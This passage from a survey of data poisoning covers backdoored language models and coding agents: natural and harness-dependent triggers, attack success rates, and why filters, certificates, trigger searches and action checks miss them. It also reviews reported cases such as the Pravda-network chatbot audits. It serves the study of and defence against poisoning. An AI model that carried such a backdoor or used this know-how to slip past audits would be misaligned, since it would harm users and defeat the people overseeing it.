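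In code repositories unlike the training tasks, neither model's backdoor worked at all when 10% or less of the fine-tuning data was poisoned. Average success was between 32.7% and 63.4% at a poison rate of 25%, and between 84.1% and 94.8% at 50%. On tasks like those in training, success was at least 85.9% at both of the higher rates, so testing only on familiar tasks would have greatly exaggerated how well the 25% attack works in unfamiliar repositories. Someone who contributes a few examples to a shared dataset would struggle to reach 25%, but a dishonest publisher of a checkpoint can use any rate.

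Planting the backdoor made the models worse at coding. Further training on clean tasks restored much of the lost ability without removing the backdoor. After this training, the smaller model scored 35.6% on one terminal benchmark, above the original model's 31.0%, although the original hadn't had the extra training. The larger model recovered less fully. Its score on a set of real software problems fell from 54.3% to 47.4% when the backdoor was planted, and was still 47.3% after the clean training.

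In another experiment, the backdoor required both an inserted string and a tool found in one particular harness, so the user's own software supplied half of the trigger. When both were present, the backdoor worked 62.8% of the time in the smaller model and 95.0% in the larger, but it never worked when the tool was missing or the harness was different. A security team that tested the checkpoint in the wrong harness would therefore miss the backdoor even if it knew the string.

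An attacker might also poison the data without touching the dataset directly. Developers often produce training examples by recording an agent at work. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) considers an attacker who tampers with the agent's environment so that a model trained on the recordings learns the backdoor.

### What small models and a fixed command leave unproved

Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, because attack success rose with each increase in model size. They are extrapolating from three small models, though, and other evidence on the effect of model size is mixed. Their post-training was also short by commercial standards. Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and post-training that gives extra weight to high-quality text, and the researchers say its effect on the poison is unknown.

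The agents were also simple. In the attack tests, each one answered a single request with a short output, which the researchers searched for the command. Another language model judged that 98.5% of the commands the path trigger produced would work as written. But the tests don't show how often a real harness would have run them, since it might have asked the user for permission or blocked network access. A working coding agent may also take dozens of steps and read many files. The *Kerkoporta* results suggest that a backdoor can still work in such a setting, but the attacker there controlled the fine-tuning.

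A more basic limit is that the command was fixed. The model had to reproduce one memorised string when it met a path with the right name. Hu and colleagues don't show that pretraining poison could teach it to adapt a command to the machine it is working on, or to recognise a trigger that depends on several facts at once. They are particularly concerned that an agent might add a subtle weakness suited to whatever program it is editing. Schuster and colleagues came close to this with insecure settings, but the attacker had also fixed each setting in advance.

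A fixed command is also easier to stop, because a system that checks actions before they run can look for it whatever the trigger was. That system would have no fixed string to match if the agent instead wrote a new weakness for each program. Nobody has yet shown that poisoned web text can make an agent write such weaknesses and that this behaviour survives post-training.

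## Detecting poisoning and limiting its effect

Defences against adversarial examples are meant to make a model give an altered input the same answer it would have given the original. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ones: adversarial training and randomised smoothing, which uses the model's most common answer across many noisy copies of an input.

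With a natural trigger, the model gets the user's unaltered input wrong. The filmgoer's sentence contains no alteration to detect, and removing the trigger would mean deleting the film's title. Hu and colleagues make the same point about file paths. Defenders therefore have to work on the training data, the training method, the trained model or the model's actions.

### Why accuracy tests miss the attack

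Suppose a developer tests a poisoned classifier on 10,000 held-out inputs, 5 of which contain the trigger, and the attack flips half of those. If $q$ is the share of test inputs with the trigger and $s$ is the share of these that flip, accuracy falls by

$$q \times s = 0.0005 \times 0.5 = 0.00025$$

or 0.025 percentage points, assuming the classifier would otherwise have got all five right. That is two or three extra mistakes in 10,000.

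A drop of this size is too small to distinguish from random variation in a typical test. If the classifier's accuracy is about 95%, the standard error on 10,000 test inputs is 0.22 percentage points, roughly nine times the drop. Even a developer who knew exactly what a clean model would have scored would need about three million test inputs to make the drop twice the standard error.

A few negative sentences about the right film would reveal the attack, but the tester has to know which film to try.

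### Sources and filters

Before training, a developer can control what enters the dataset. Hu and colleagues suggest preferring trusted sources, giving anonymous web text less weight and screening the rest for poison. They doubt that screening is enough on its own, because an attack may need so few documents that a filter would have to catch nearly all of them.

In their experiments, the main attack used about 500,000 poisoned documents, which made up 0.1% of the training text, so the whole dataset was equivalent to about 500 million documents. A hypothetical filter that caught 99% of the poison would leave 5,000 poisoned documents, and one of the backdoors still left a trace with half that many. If the filter also mistakenly discarded 1% of the clean text, the developer would lose about 5 million clean documents. Against an attack with only 2,500 documents, the filter would discard about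 2,000 clean documents for every poisoned one.

No filter is known to be that accurate on natural triggers. The two rankings in the 2021 film-review experiments were only about four times better than chance, and the quality filters that Graf and colleagues tested on web comments weren't designed to find poison. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues report poison that survived all 11 data-level defences they tried. They recommend combining records of the data's origin with audits of the trained model.

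Provenance records show where each text came from, when it was collected and who could have edited it. They can reveal patterns that aren't visible in the text itself. Fifty glowing sentences about a film might each look ordinary, but they look less so if they all come from accounts opened in the same week. Provenance also helps after an attack, since a developer who finds one poisoned document can remove everything else from the same source.

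It has limits, though. Much of the web is anonymous, and a reputable site may carry comments from strangers. After the work of Carlini and colleagues, some dataset maintainers adopted fingerprint checks, which show that a file hasn't changed since someone listed it. But the file could have been malicious from the start.

### Whether a planted trigger differs from a natural feature

Many filters try to find poisoned examples by looking for outliers, data points that don't fit with the rest. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that this can't work in general. Statisticians can find corrupted data when they know something about the clean data, such as that it follows a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of natural photographs, so a pattern that predicts a label could have been planted by an attacker or could occur naturally.

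Khaddaj and colleagues support the argument with two demonstrations on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the first, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the training photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged, so each poisoned example was a fairly realistic, correctly labelled picture of a cat in a hat. The trained classifier then tended to classify images as cats when they added a hat.

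In the second, they didn't change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph made an ordinary classifier predict "tennis ball". The ball works just like a backdoor trigger, although nobody planted it. They also cite earlier work in which deer antlers had a similar effect on CIFAR-10.

The same ambiguity can arise with film reviews. If a dataset contains 50 sentences about a film and all are positive, someone may have poisoned it, or the film may be good.

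It follows that every method of detecting backdoors has to assume something about the data or the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by their assumptions and give a way in which each can fail:

- **Poisoned examples form a separate group inside the network.** An attacker who knows about the defence can avoid this.
- **The trigger has a certain size or shape.** A hat doesn't fit the usual assumptions.
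- **Poisoned examples don't help the model with clean data.** Poisoned examples with correct labels can break this rule.
- **The features that the model needs are common.** Each one has to appear in more examples than the attacker can poison. In practice, models also rely on rare features.

They propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. For a feature $\phi$, let $g_\phi(k)$ be a model's average performance on new examples with that feature after training on exactly $k$ others that have it. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

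$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

One defence removes the training examples that contain the strongest feature, on the assumption that this feature is the planted trigger. A feature is strong if a few examples containing it quickly improve the model's accuracy on other examples that contain it. A rare dog breed is a strong feature, while grass is a weak one because more photographs with grass in them change little. If a natural feature were stronger than the planted trigger, it would make a better trigger itself, and a defence would have no reason to flag the planted one first. The method worked against a variety of standard backdoor attacks.

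The assumption fits natural triggers less well. An attacker who wants a model to describe a product slightly more favorably may be satisfied with a weak effect. Natural triggers also appear in unpoisoned examples, so removing every example that contains one would delete the genuine reviews of the film along with the planted ones.

The argument applies only to what anyone can learn from the data alone, and developers often know more. A person who reads a scathing review labelled "positive" can see the mistake without assuming anything about how reviews are distributed. Reading a review doesn't reveal whether its opinion was planted, however, because an honest customer could have written the same praise of a car maker. Planted and honest praise differ only in author and motive, and provenance is the only defence described so far that gives any information about either.

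### Splitting the training data

Another approach limits the effect of poisoned examples without identifying them. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, train many separate models and let them vote:

1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of $k$ parts. The rule looks only at the example itself, so adding one example can't move any others.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each part.
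3. For each new input, the models vote, and the label with the most votes wins.

An added example ends up in one part, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning label has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, the answer stays the same for any set of changes up to

$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Depending on how the system breaks ties, the true number can be one lower. Adding or deleting an example counts as one change, and replacing one counts as two.

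Suppose 100 models vote on a film review, 70 for "negative" and 30 for "positive". Then $\rho = 20$, so 20 added examples could not have changed the result, whatever they contained. Each input has its own value of $\rho$, called its certificate.

The developer doesn't need a clean dataset to calculate it. If an attacker added at most 20 examples, removing them also takes at most 20 changes, so training on the clean data would have produced the same answer. That answer may still be wrong for reasons other than the poisoning.

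The method is useful here because the formula doesn't include a trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this kind of defence covers attacks on unmodified test inputs as well as backdoors with an added pattern.

However, this protection leaves each model with little training data. Certifying the prediction for a film review against 50 added examples, the number in the 2021 experiment, would take at least 100 models that all agreed. Each would train on only about 670 of the 67,349 examples, and most of these subsets would contain few or no sentences about any particular film.

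The method's protection depends heavily on the task. For handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 added examples. For German traffic signs, they could do so against only 20, and for CIFAR-10 only 9, which is less than 0.02% of its 50,000 training images.

Some of this weakness may be unavoidable. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if an accurate prediction requires at least $n$ clean examples, the number of poisoned examples that a dataset of $N$ examples can tolerate is roughly proportional to $N/n$. If the conjecture is true, tasks that take many examples to learn would be hard to protect by any method. Splitting the data would be within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided each model learns as efficiently as possible from its small part of the data.

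### How this differs from randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing offers a similar guarantee against adversarial examples. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, state the theorem behind it. If the most common label among the noisy copies has probability $p_a$ and the second has probability $p_b$, the answer is the same for every input within a distance

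$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_a) - \Phi^{-1}(p_b)\right)$$

of the original. Here $\sigma$ is the amount of noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and probabilities of 90% and 10%, $R$ is about 0.64.

On ImageNet, their method was correct and certified for 74% of images at a distance of 0.5, 64% at 1.0 and 29% at 3.0. They tested 100 images, so the first figure has a margin of error of about 9 points. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 1.0 is enough to change one colour value in one pixel from its minimum to its maximum, or every value in the picture by a tiny amount. Certification also takes a lot of computing. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with the original method takes over 1,500 GPU-hours.

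| | Randomised smoothing | Splitting the training data |
|---|---|---|
| **What votes** | One model, on many noisy copies of the input | Many models, on the same input |
| **What the attacker may change** | The input, up to a distance $R$ | The training data, up to $\rho$ additions or deletions |
| **What stays the same** | The answer to every nearby input | The answer that any nearby training set would give |
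| **Protection from a natural trigger** | None | Up to $\rho$ poisoned examples |
| **Main cost** | Many classifications of each input | Many models, each with less training data |

Smoothing can even certify a poisoned answer. If a model has learned to label green cars as birds, it may label every noisy copy of a green car "bird", and the theorem then guarantees the same label for slightly different pictures of the car.

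### Current guarantees for language models

In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) write that splitting the training data remains the leading certified defence against general poisoning. The usual calculation assumes that a single poisoned example can overturn a model's vote. They instead calculate how many changed labels are needed to overturn each vote. On CIFAR-10, they could certify the median test image against up to 26.5% more changed labels with 10 parts than the older method could with 1,000. But this improvement applies only to attackers who change labels, who can do less than attackers who add new text. The main results also use an idealised, infinitely wide network.

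Language models pose a further problem, because a change to one token affects all later ones. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) separates two guarantees. The first is that an attacker can't change the output at all, and the second is that the attacker can't make the model produce a particular harmful output. The second is often the one that matters, since a harmless answer can start with many different words.

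They tested the second guarantee on tool calls by agents. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the models choose a different valid tool. The maximum possible with 500 models is about 250, so the models must have agreed almost completely on these requests.

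However, even with no attack, the system chose the right tool only 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. Running the 500 models one after another on a single GPU took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made inference about six times faster, but reduced the accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163 examples.

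Guarantees for free text are much weaker. In a test with preference data split among 20 models, simple voting guaranteed that one poisoned example would leave about the first six tokens of an answer unchanged on average. With nine poisoned examples, the guaranteed average fell to half a token or less. Voting with a run-off between the leading tokens raised it to roughly one token.

Voting may still help where no guarantee applies. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data to make models mention Trump, Tesla, Starbucks or immigration. With 20 models, a certificate can cover at most about ten poisoned examples, far fewer than this attack used. Voting reduced the attack's success rate for all four targets in all three models they tested. The highest success rate against a single model was 48.9%, for Tesla, and voting reduced it to 5.7%. This may be because different models mention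 the target at different points in an answer, so it rarely wins the vote for any one token.

Ghitu and Wicker say that triggered backdoors remain an open problem. A certificate holds only for the exact input the developer calculates it on, and inserting a trigger changes that input. A natural trigger is already in the user's request, so a certificate for that request covers it.

The guarantee doesn't cover pretraining, which is a more serious gap for ordinary users. All 500 tool-calling models started from the same pretrained model, so any poison in its web text would have affected every vote. Extending the guarantee to pretraining would mean training hundreds of language models from scratch on separate parts of the web, each with a small fraction of the data.

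### Searching a finished model for its trigger

Someone who downloads a model usually doesn't have the training data and can't control how the developer used it. For the ToxScreen benchmark of July 2026, Hughes and colleagues assumed that a tester can read the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to worry about. The tester doesn't know the trigger or whether the model is poisoned, and has no clean version to compare it with.

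The 800 or so backdoored models had 1 to 70 billion parameters and came from six base models. The table gives the range of success rates across the six, using the most effective backdoor of each kind in each base model.

| Planted behaviour | With the trigger | Without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| **Complying with harmful requests** | 22% to 82% | 0% to 45% |
| **Labelling harmful requests as safe** | 15% to 100% | 0% to 14% |
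| **Writing in a very negative tone** | 5% to 85% | 1% to 3% |
| **Writing negatively about one person** | 55% to 100% | 0% to 3% |

Hughes and colleagues first tried a simple search. They added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the planted behaviour appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

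This result is of limited use to a real tester because the list already contained the trigger, and the researchers inserted each candidate where the trigger had been in training. A tester without this knowledge could try every token in the vocabulary, but 24,000 tokens can form 576 million two-token phrases.

Some of the first-place rankings are also meaningless. In one model meant to detect harmful requests, 97% of the random tokens made it answer "safe", so the trigger hardly stood out. In another model, which complied with harmful requests, the trigger ranked only 345th, and many other tokens also made the model comply.

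The researchers also tried three methods that use gradients to build a trigger from scratch. None found the planted trigger. Instead, they produced adversarial examples, generic strings that made the models misbehave much like the universal adversarial triggers described earlier. A tester who finds such a string learns that the model has a weakness, but not whether anyone planted it. Khaddaj and colleagues described the same ambiguity for images.

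To separate the two, Hughes and colleagues measured how a candidate string changes the link between the input and the model's parameters. Let $B$ be a number that shows how strongly the model represents a behaviour such as refusal. They calculated

$$\sigma_1 = \left\lVert \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \Theta\, \partial x} \right\rVert, \qquad r(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x \text{ with } c)}{\sigma_1(x \text{ without } c)}$$

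Roughly, $\sigma_1$ measures how much a small change to the input $x$ alters the effect of the parameters $\Theta$ on the behaviour. Planted triggers tended to reduce it sharply, giving a low ratio $r$, while most of the other successful strings did not. Keeping only candidates with $r$ of at most 0.80 removed most false positives and kept nearly all the real triggers. The description of the method gives a cut-off of 0.70, so the best value for a new model is unclear. The test can only sort candidates that the tester already has.

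### When the trigger is a person

The last row of the table, where the target was Elon Musk, comes closest to an attack on ordinary users. The success rate was 95% in the smallest model, 55% in the 12-billion-parameter model and 100% in the largest, with no steady trend in between.

The comparison figures of 0% to 3% are weak evidence of precision, because they come from prompts that don't mention Musk and the scoring counts only answers about him. A better comparison would be the share of negative answers a clean model gives to the same prompts about Musk, but the published table doesn't include it.

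Hughes and colleagues consider this the hardest attack in the benchmark to detect. Searching for odd tokens can't reveal it, because the researchers added none to the prompts. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's test of candidate names might reveal it, but only if the right person is among the candidates.

A backdoor is easier to find if phrases similar to its trigger also activate it. One version of Llama-3.1-8B learned to comply with harmful requests that mentioned Joe Biden. Phrases naming Donald Trump or Barack Obama, which the researchers hadn't used as triggers, set off the behaviour up to 97% of the time. A tester could therefore have discovered the problem by naming a different prominent American politician. Part of this effect may be a general weakness, since half of the random candidate triggers in a search on the same base model made it comply at least 53% of the time.

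### Other signs of tampering

Of four common benchmarks, only TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, showed a possible sign of poisoning. Backdoored models' scores on it differed by up to 10 points from those of clean models that Hughes and colleagues had fine-tuned in the same way. Backdoors that removed refusals lowered the score, while those that made the model negative about a topic or person raised it. On the other three benchmarks, the backdoored models stayed within about 2.5 points of the clean ones.

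Hughes and colleagues suggest that developers treat such shifts as a sign of tampering. But they measured the shifts against matching clean models, which they assume a real tester doesn't have. Without a clean model to compare against, a high TruthfulQA score looks like a good result. A developer who fine-tunes a model on purchased data, however, can make a similar comparison by training another copy on data they trust.

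The researchers also tried to remove backdoors by pruning, which deletes parts of a network. This partly worked for refusals. Removing half of the attention heads, the parts of the network that relate tokens to each other, cut the rate of harmful compliance from about 21% to 10%, but it also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by about a quarter.

Pruning did little to remove planted negativity. Removing half of the structure cut the success rate from 46% to about 26%, with a similar loss of general ability. With 90% removed, the models were negative 61% to 81% of the time, though their knowledge scores had fallen to chance. Output from such a damaged model may not mean much, but the result gives no reason to expect that a planted opinion is stored in a small part of the network that someone could remove.

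### Checking actions and comparing models

If a backdoor gets past these defences, a system can still limit the damage while the model is in use. Hu and colleagues consider this the more practical defence for agents, because nobody can guarantee clean data. Whatever the trigger is, a harmful command does no damage until it runs. The system can keep the agent in an isolated environment, give it only the permissions it needs, restrict it to approved commands, ask a person to confirm risky ones, or have a classifier check each command first.

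Hu and colleagues discuss these measures but don't report testing them against their backdoors. False alarms are likely to be the main difficulty. If a check wrongly stops 1% of legitimate commands and a task takes 50 commands, about 40% of tasks will be interrupted. People who have to approve many harmless commands may stop reading them. Installing software often involves downloading and running a program from the internet, so a rule against every such command would block ordinary work.

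Ghitu and Wicker suggest showing the person who approves an action how easily poisoning could change its details. In their example, an assistant prepares a bank transfer and marks each detail according to how many poisoned examples it would take to change it. The employee approving the transfer would know whether to check the amount or the recipient by hand.

Action checks can't stop a slanted answer, because there is no forbidden command in a sentence that praises one car maker over another. For answers like these, a user or company can ask several independently trained models the same question. If each of three models has a 10% chance of carrying the same backdoor, and these chances are independent, the probability that at least two carry it is

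$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

or 2.8%. In practice the chances may not be independent, because many developers train on text from Common Crawl, and one set of planted pages could reach several models. In the extreme case where the models are always poisoned together, asking three of them is no safer than asking one.

Disagreement between models is also easier to interpret for some outputs than for others. If two models translate a German word as "iced coffee" and a third as "hot coffee", the difference is worth investigating. But two clean models may differ in how favorably they describe a company, so a single comparison proves little. A tester would need many prompts about the company and its competitors, as in the steering experiments with control entities. The tester would still have to choose which company to test, but wouldn't need access to anyone's training data.

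## Cases reported outside the laboratory

None of the cases below is a confirmed example of someone planting a natural trigger in a deployed model, although people often describe several of them as data poisoning. An experimenter knows which examples are poisoned and can train a clean model for comparison, whereas an outside investigator usually has only the model's answers. To confirm poisoning, the investigator has to show that someone changed the training data and that this changed predictions on ordinary users' inputs. If the model is part of a chatbot that can search the web, the investigator must also rule out that the chatbot found the planted text while answering. Text found that way changes the model's context, as in a prompt injection, and not its parameters.

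### Tay and the Gmail spam filter

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter, in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist and abusive messages. Tay became a standard example of users poisoning a model, but the public evidence doesn't show how much of the abuse, if any, came from changes to the model's parameters. Users could get Tay to post offensive text by telling it to repeat their words, which requires no training. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability but didn't explain in detail how users' messages affected later answers.

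The attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter are better documented. In *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview based on work at Google, Bursztein (2018) reports that advanced spammers regularly marked huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to mislead the filter. At least four large attempts took place between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. A successful attempt would let more spam reach people who had no part in the attack, but Bursztein doesn't report whether any of the four changed the filter's predictions.

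Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data any small group can supply, comparing each new classifier with the previous one, and requiring it to pass a fixed set of test cases before launch. The overview also counts as poisoning a 2017 campaign in which users of the forum 4chan gave CNN's app thousands of one-star ratings to lower its ranking in app stores. Bad ratings can lower a ranking without any model learning from them, so this isn't clearly data poisoning in the usual sense.

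### A third of answers, or a twentieth

The largest public dispute concerns the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites in dozens of languages that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin sources. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) cites an estimate of 3.6 million articles a year. One of the network's English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, concluded from such figures that the network was probably meant to influence AI models rather than human readers.

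NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: as an innocent user, as someone who assumed the claim was true, and as someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. An answer counted as repeating the claim even if it advised caution.

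Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate a few weeks later. On 22 April 2025, they put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which produced 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, and about a third of the other 30 that cited a Pravda site presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports".

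The wording of the questions could explain much of the gap. One of NewsGuard's prompts was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which assumes that the Ukrainian president banned Donald Trump's social network. He hadn't, but six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, a question that is easier to answer with "no".

NewsGuard's headline figure combines its three kinds of prompt equally. If the innocent prompts had produced false answers 5% of the time, the other two kinds would have needed an average rate of

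$$\frac{3 \times 33.55\% - 5\%}{2} \approx 48\%$$

to give the published total. That is plausible, so the two audits may not contradict each other about innocent questions. They also used different sets of chatbots and claims, and Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of prompts.

The smaller figure also has a weakness, because the 416 answers came from only 13 questions and three of the four chatbots nearly always gave the same verdict when asked again. Repeating a question shows how stable an answer is, but gives little evidence of how the chatbot would handle other claims.

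### Newer audits

Results from 2026 also depend heavily on the choice of questions. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes by far the largest audit, in which a program generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine. Five leading models gave nearly 90,000 answers. Less than 10% of the answers to questions about propaganda agreed with it, and the rate was even lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. More than half of the answers that presented the Kremlin's perspective also cast doubt on it.

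NewsGuard's own later work was also more reassuring. In August 2026 it helped the US broadcaster NPR test how AI tools handled false claims spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots debunked most of the claims, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

The Global Disinformation Index, which monitors disinformation, tested models on topics it chose for their lack of mainstream coverage, whether little or none. Its report *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) says that Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71%. A study by the British think tank Demos covered claims from a single Russian propaganda outlet. About one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, according to InternetUA's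 *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the study.

| Audit | What it asked about | Answers | Share repeating or supporting the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | 15 false claims, each in three styles | 450 from 10 chatbots | 33.55% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 13 yes-or-no questions | 416 from 4 chatbots | 5% |
| Demos, 2026 | Claims from one Russian outlet | 3,000 from 5 models | About 17% |
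| GDI, 2026 | Topics with little mainstream coverage | 128 from each of 2 models | 70% and 71% |
| Greene and Shapiro, 2026 | Kremlin propaganda and Ukraine news | Nearly 90,000 from 5 models | Under 10% for propaganda questions |

The rates can't be read as a trend over time, because each audit used different questions and a different definition of a bad answer. The low figure from Greene and Shapiro is the most relevant to ordinary users, since few people ask about obscure claims that only propaganda sites have covered. People who do ask about such claims are much more likely to get a bad answer.

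### Search or training

These audits measured what chatbots wrote and, in some cases, which sites they cited. A false answer could have come from the model's training or from a web page it had just found.

Much of NewsGuard's evidence suggests that the chatbots found the false claims through web search rather than learning them in training. Of the 450 answers, 56 linked directly to a Pravda story containing a false claim. One chatbot repeated a story about Ukrainian fighters burning an effigy of Trump and attributed it to a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025. NewsGuard published its audit about two weeks later, which left very little time for a developer to collect the article, train a model on it and release the model.

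The audit didn't measure what any model had learned in training, but accounts of it blur the distinction between retrieved data and training data. NewsGuard's own article first describes an attack on the "retrieved data" of chatbots but later discusses saturating their training data. The headline of Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) presents the audit as a finding about training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a language model for European languages, cites the one-third figure among its reasons for filtering Russian-language training data. The filtering has other justifications, such as Russian laws that suppress opposing views.

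Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to "data voids", topics with few reliable sources. All 34 citations appeared in answers to NewsGuard's prompts or to questions about very specific claims found only in Pravda stories. Three questions about widely covered claims produced no Pravda citations. This pattern is consistent with a search engine returning Pravda pages when it can find little else.

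It explains the false answers less well. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims, but never cited a Pravda site. Those answers might have come from other web pages or from training, or Gemini might have made them up. Alyukov and colleagues report in an appendix that all four chatbots could search the web and that each chatbot controlled when it searched. The audit therefore gives little evidence that training caused the false answers, but can't rule it out.

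An auditor could investigate whether a false answer comes from retrieval or training by asking the same model the question with search on and off. If the false answer disappears without search, retrieval is the likely cause. If it remains, training is one possible cause, but the question itself is another, because a model can accept a false premise that wasn't in its training data. The auditor could also ask about claims that first appeared after the training data was collected, because training on those claims can't explain why the model repeats them.

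### Propaganda in the training data

In April 2026, *Pravda in the pipeline*, a report by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, provided direct evidence about training data. It found that the web archive Common Crawl held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. One monthly release of the archive contains about 2 billion items, so even if all 40,000 articles were in the same release, they would make up 0.002% of it. Quality filters also discard most web pages before training.

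DFRLab then tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, had memorised known propaganda. The researchers gave it the opening of an article and checked whether it continued with the original text. The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.

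The researchers couldn't usefully run this test on the Pravda network, because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and most Pravda articles are newer. Another Russian operation had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive, but the researchers couldn't get the model to reproduce any of its text. That doesn't prove Meta filtered those pages out, since models don't memorise everything they train on.

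DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data. The RT result is good evidence that one propaganda article entered a model's training data. But ordinary users don't prompt a model with the first sentence of an RT article, and DFRLab didn't test whether training on the article had changed the model's answers to questions about Ukraine.

The best evidence of an effect on ordinary questions concerns state media more generally. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue from six studies that government control of the media already affects models through their training data. In one study, models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. The paper calls this result correlational and uses further studies to examine the cause. In two audits of commercial models, Waight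 and colleagues found that questions in Chinese produced more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions than the same questions in English.

The language of the question acts much like a natural trigger here. A user who writes in Chinese activates it with an ordinary question, and may not know that an English speaker would get a different answer. But governments had reasons to control the media long before language models existed, and developers collected the resulting text themselves. Without evidence that someone published that text to change a model, it is biased training data rather than a planted backdoor.

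State media can also make up a far larger share of training data than the poison in most pretraining experiments, which was usually 0.1% or less. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) matched an open collection of web text against a database of state-controlled outlets. State media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur text, the highest share reported for any language. Many of those articles presumably have nothing to do with a given political question, so 17.8% is an upper limit on slanted text from these outlets, not a poison rate.

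### Campaigns to spoil AI models

Some opponents of AI want to make models worse at everything. In August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a growing online movement to feed future models misleading or corrupted material until people find them too unreliable to use.

This is an attempt to degrade a model rather than steer it towards particular answers to particular questions. The two attacks on SpamBayes in 2008 differed in the same way, since one made the filter useless and the other blocked chosen emails. Degradation requires no trigger and would affect ordinary users if it worked. But the experiments by Halder and colleagues suggest that the damage depends on the corrupted share of the data, so a campaign would have to produce more material as training sets grew.

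Poisoning that harms a model's overall performance also shows up in the tests developers already run, and they can then discard the suspect data or keep using the previous model.

It is unknown whether the movement has made any deployed model measurably worse. Models also make mistakes without sabotage, so bad answers alone don't prove that sabotage caused them. Measuring the effect would require comparing the model with a matching one trained without the poisoned data, and for a commercial system, only the developer could train that second model.

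### Why confirmed cases are hard to find

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that nobody has planted a natural trigger. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues note in *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) that developers don't usually publish full details of their training data. An outsider can search Common Crawl for planted pages, but can't see which of them a company kept for training.

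The effects may also be small, and outsiders rarely have a clean copy of a commercial model for comparison. If poisoning raised the share of answers that favour one car maker from 50% to 55%, an investigator would need about 1,600 independent answers from the poisoned model, and as many from a clean one, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Researchers have no universal standard for judging bias, so some auditors use easier measures. The US think tank FDD (2026), for example, counted the sources that chatbots cite. Counting citations is useful for studying search, but it could miss poisoning entirely because a model can repeat a claim stored in its parameters without citing a source.

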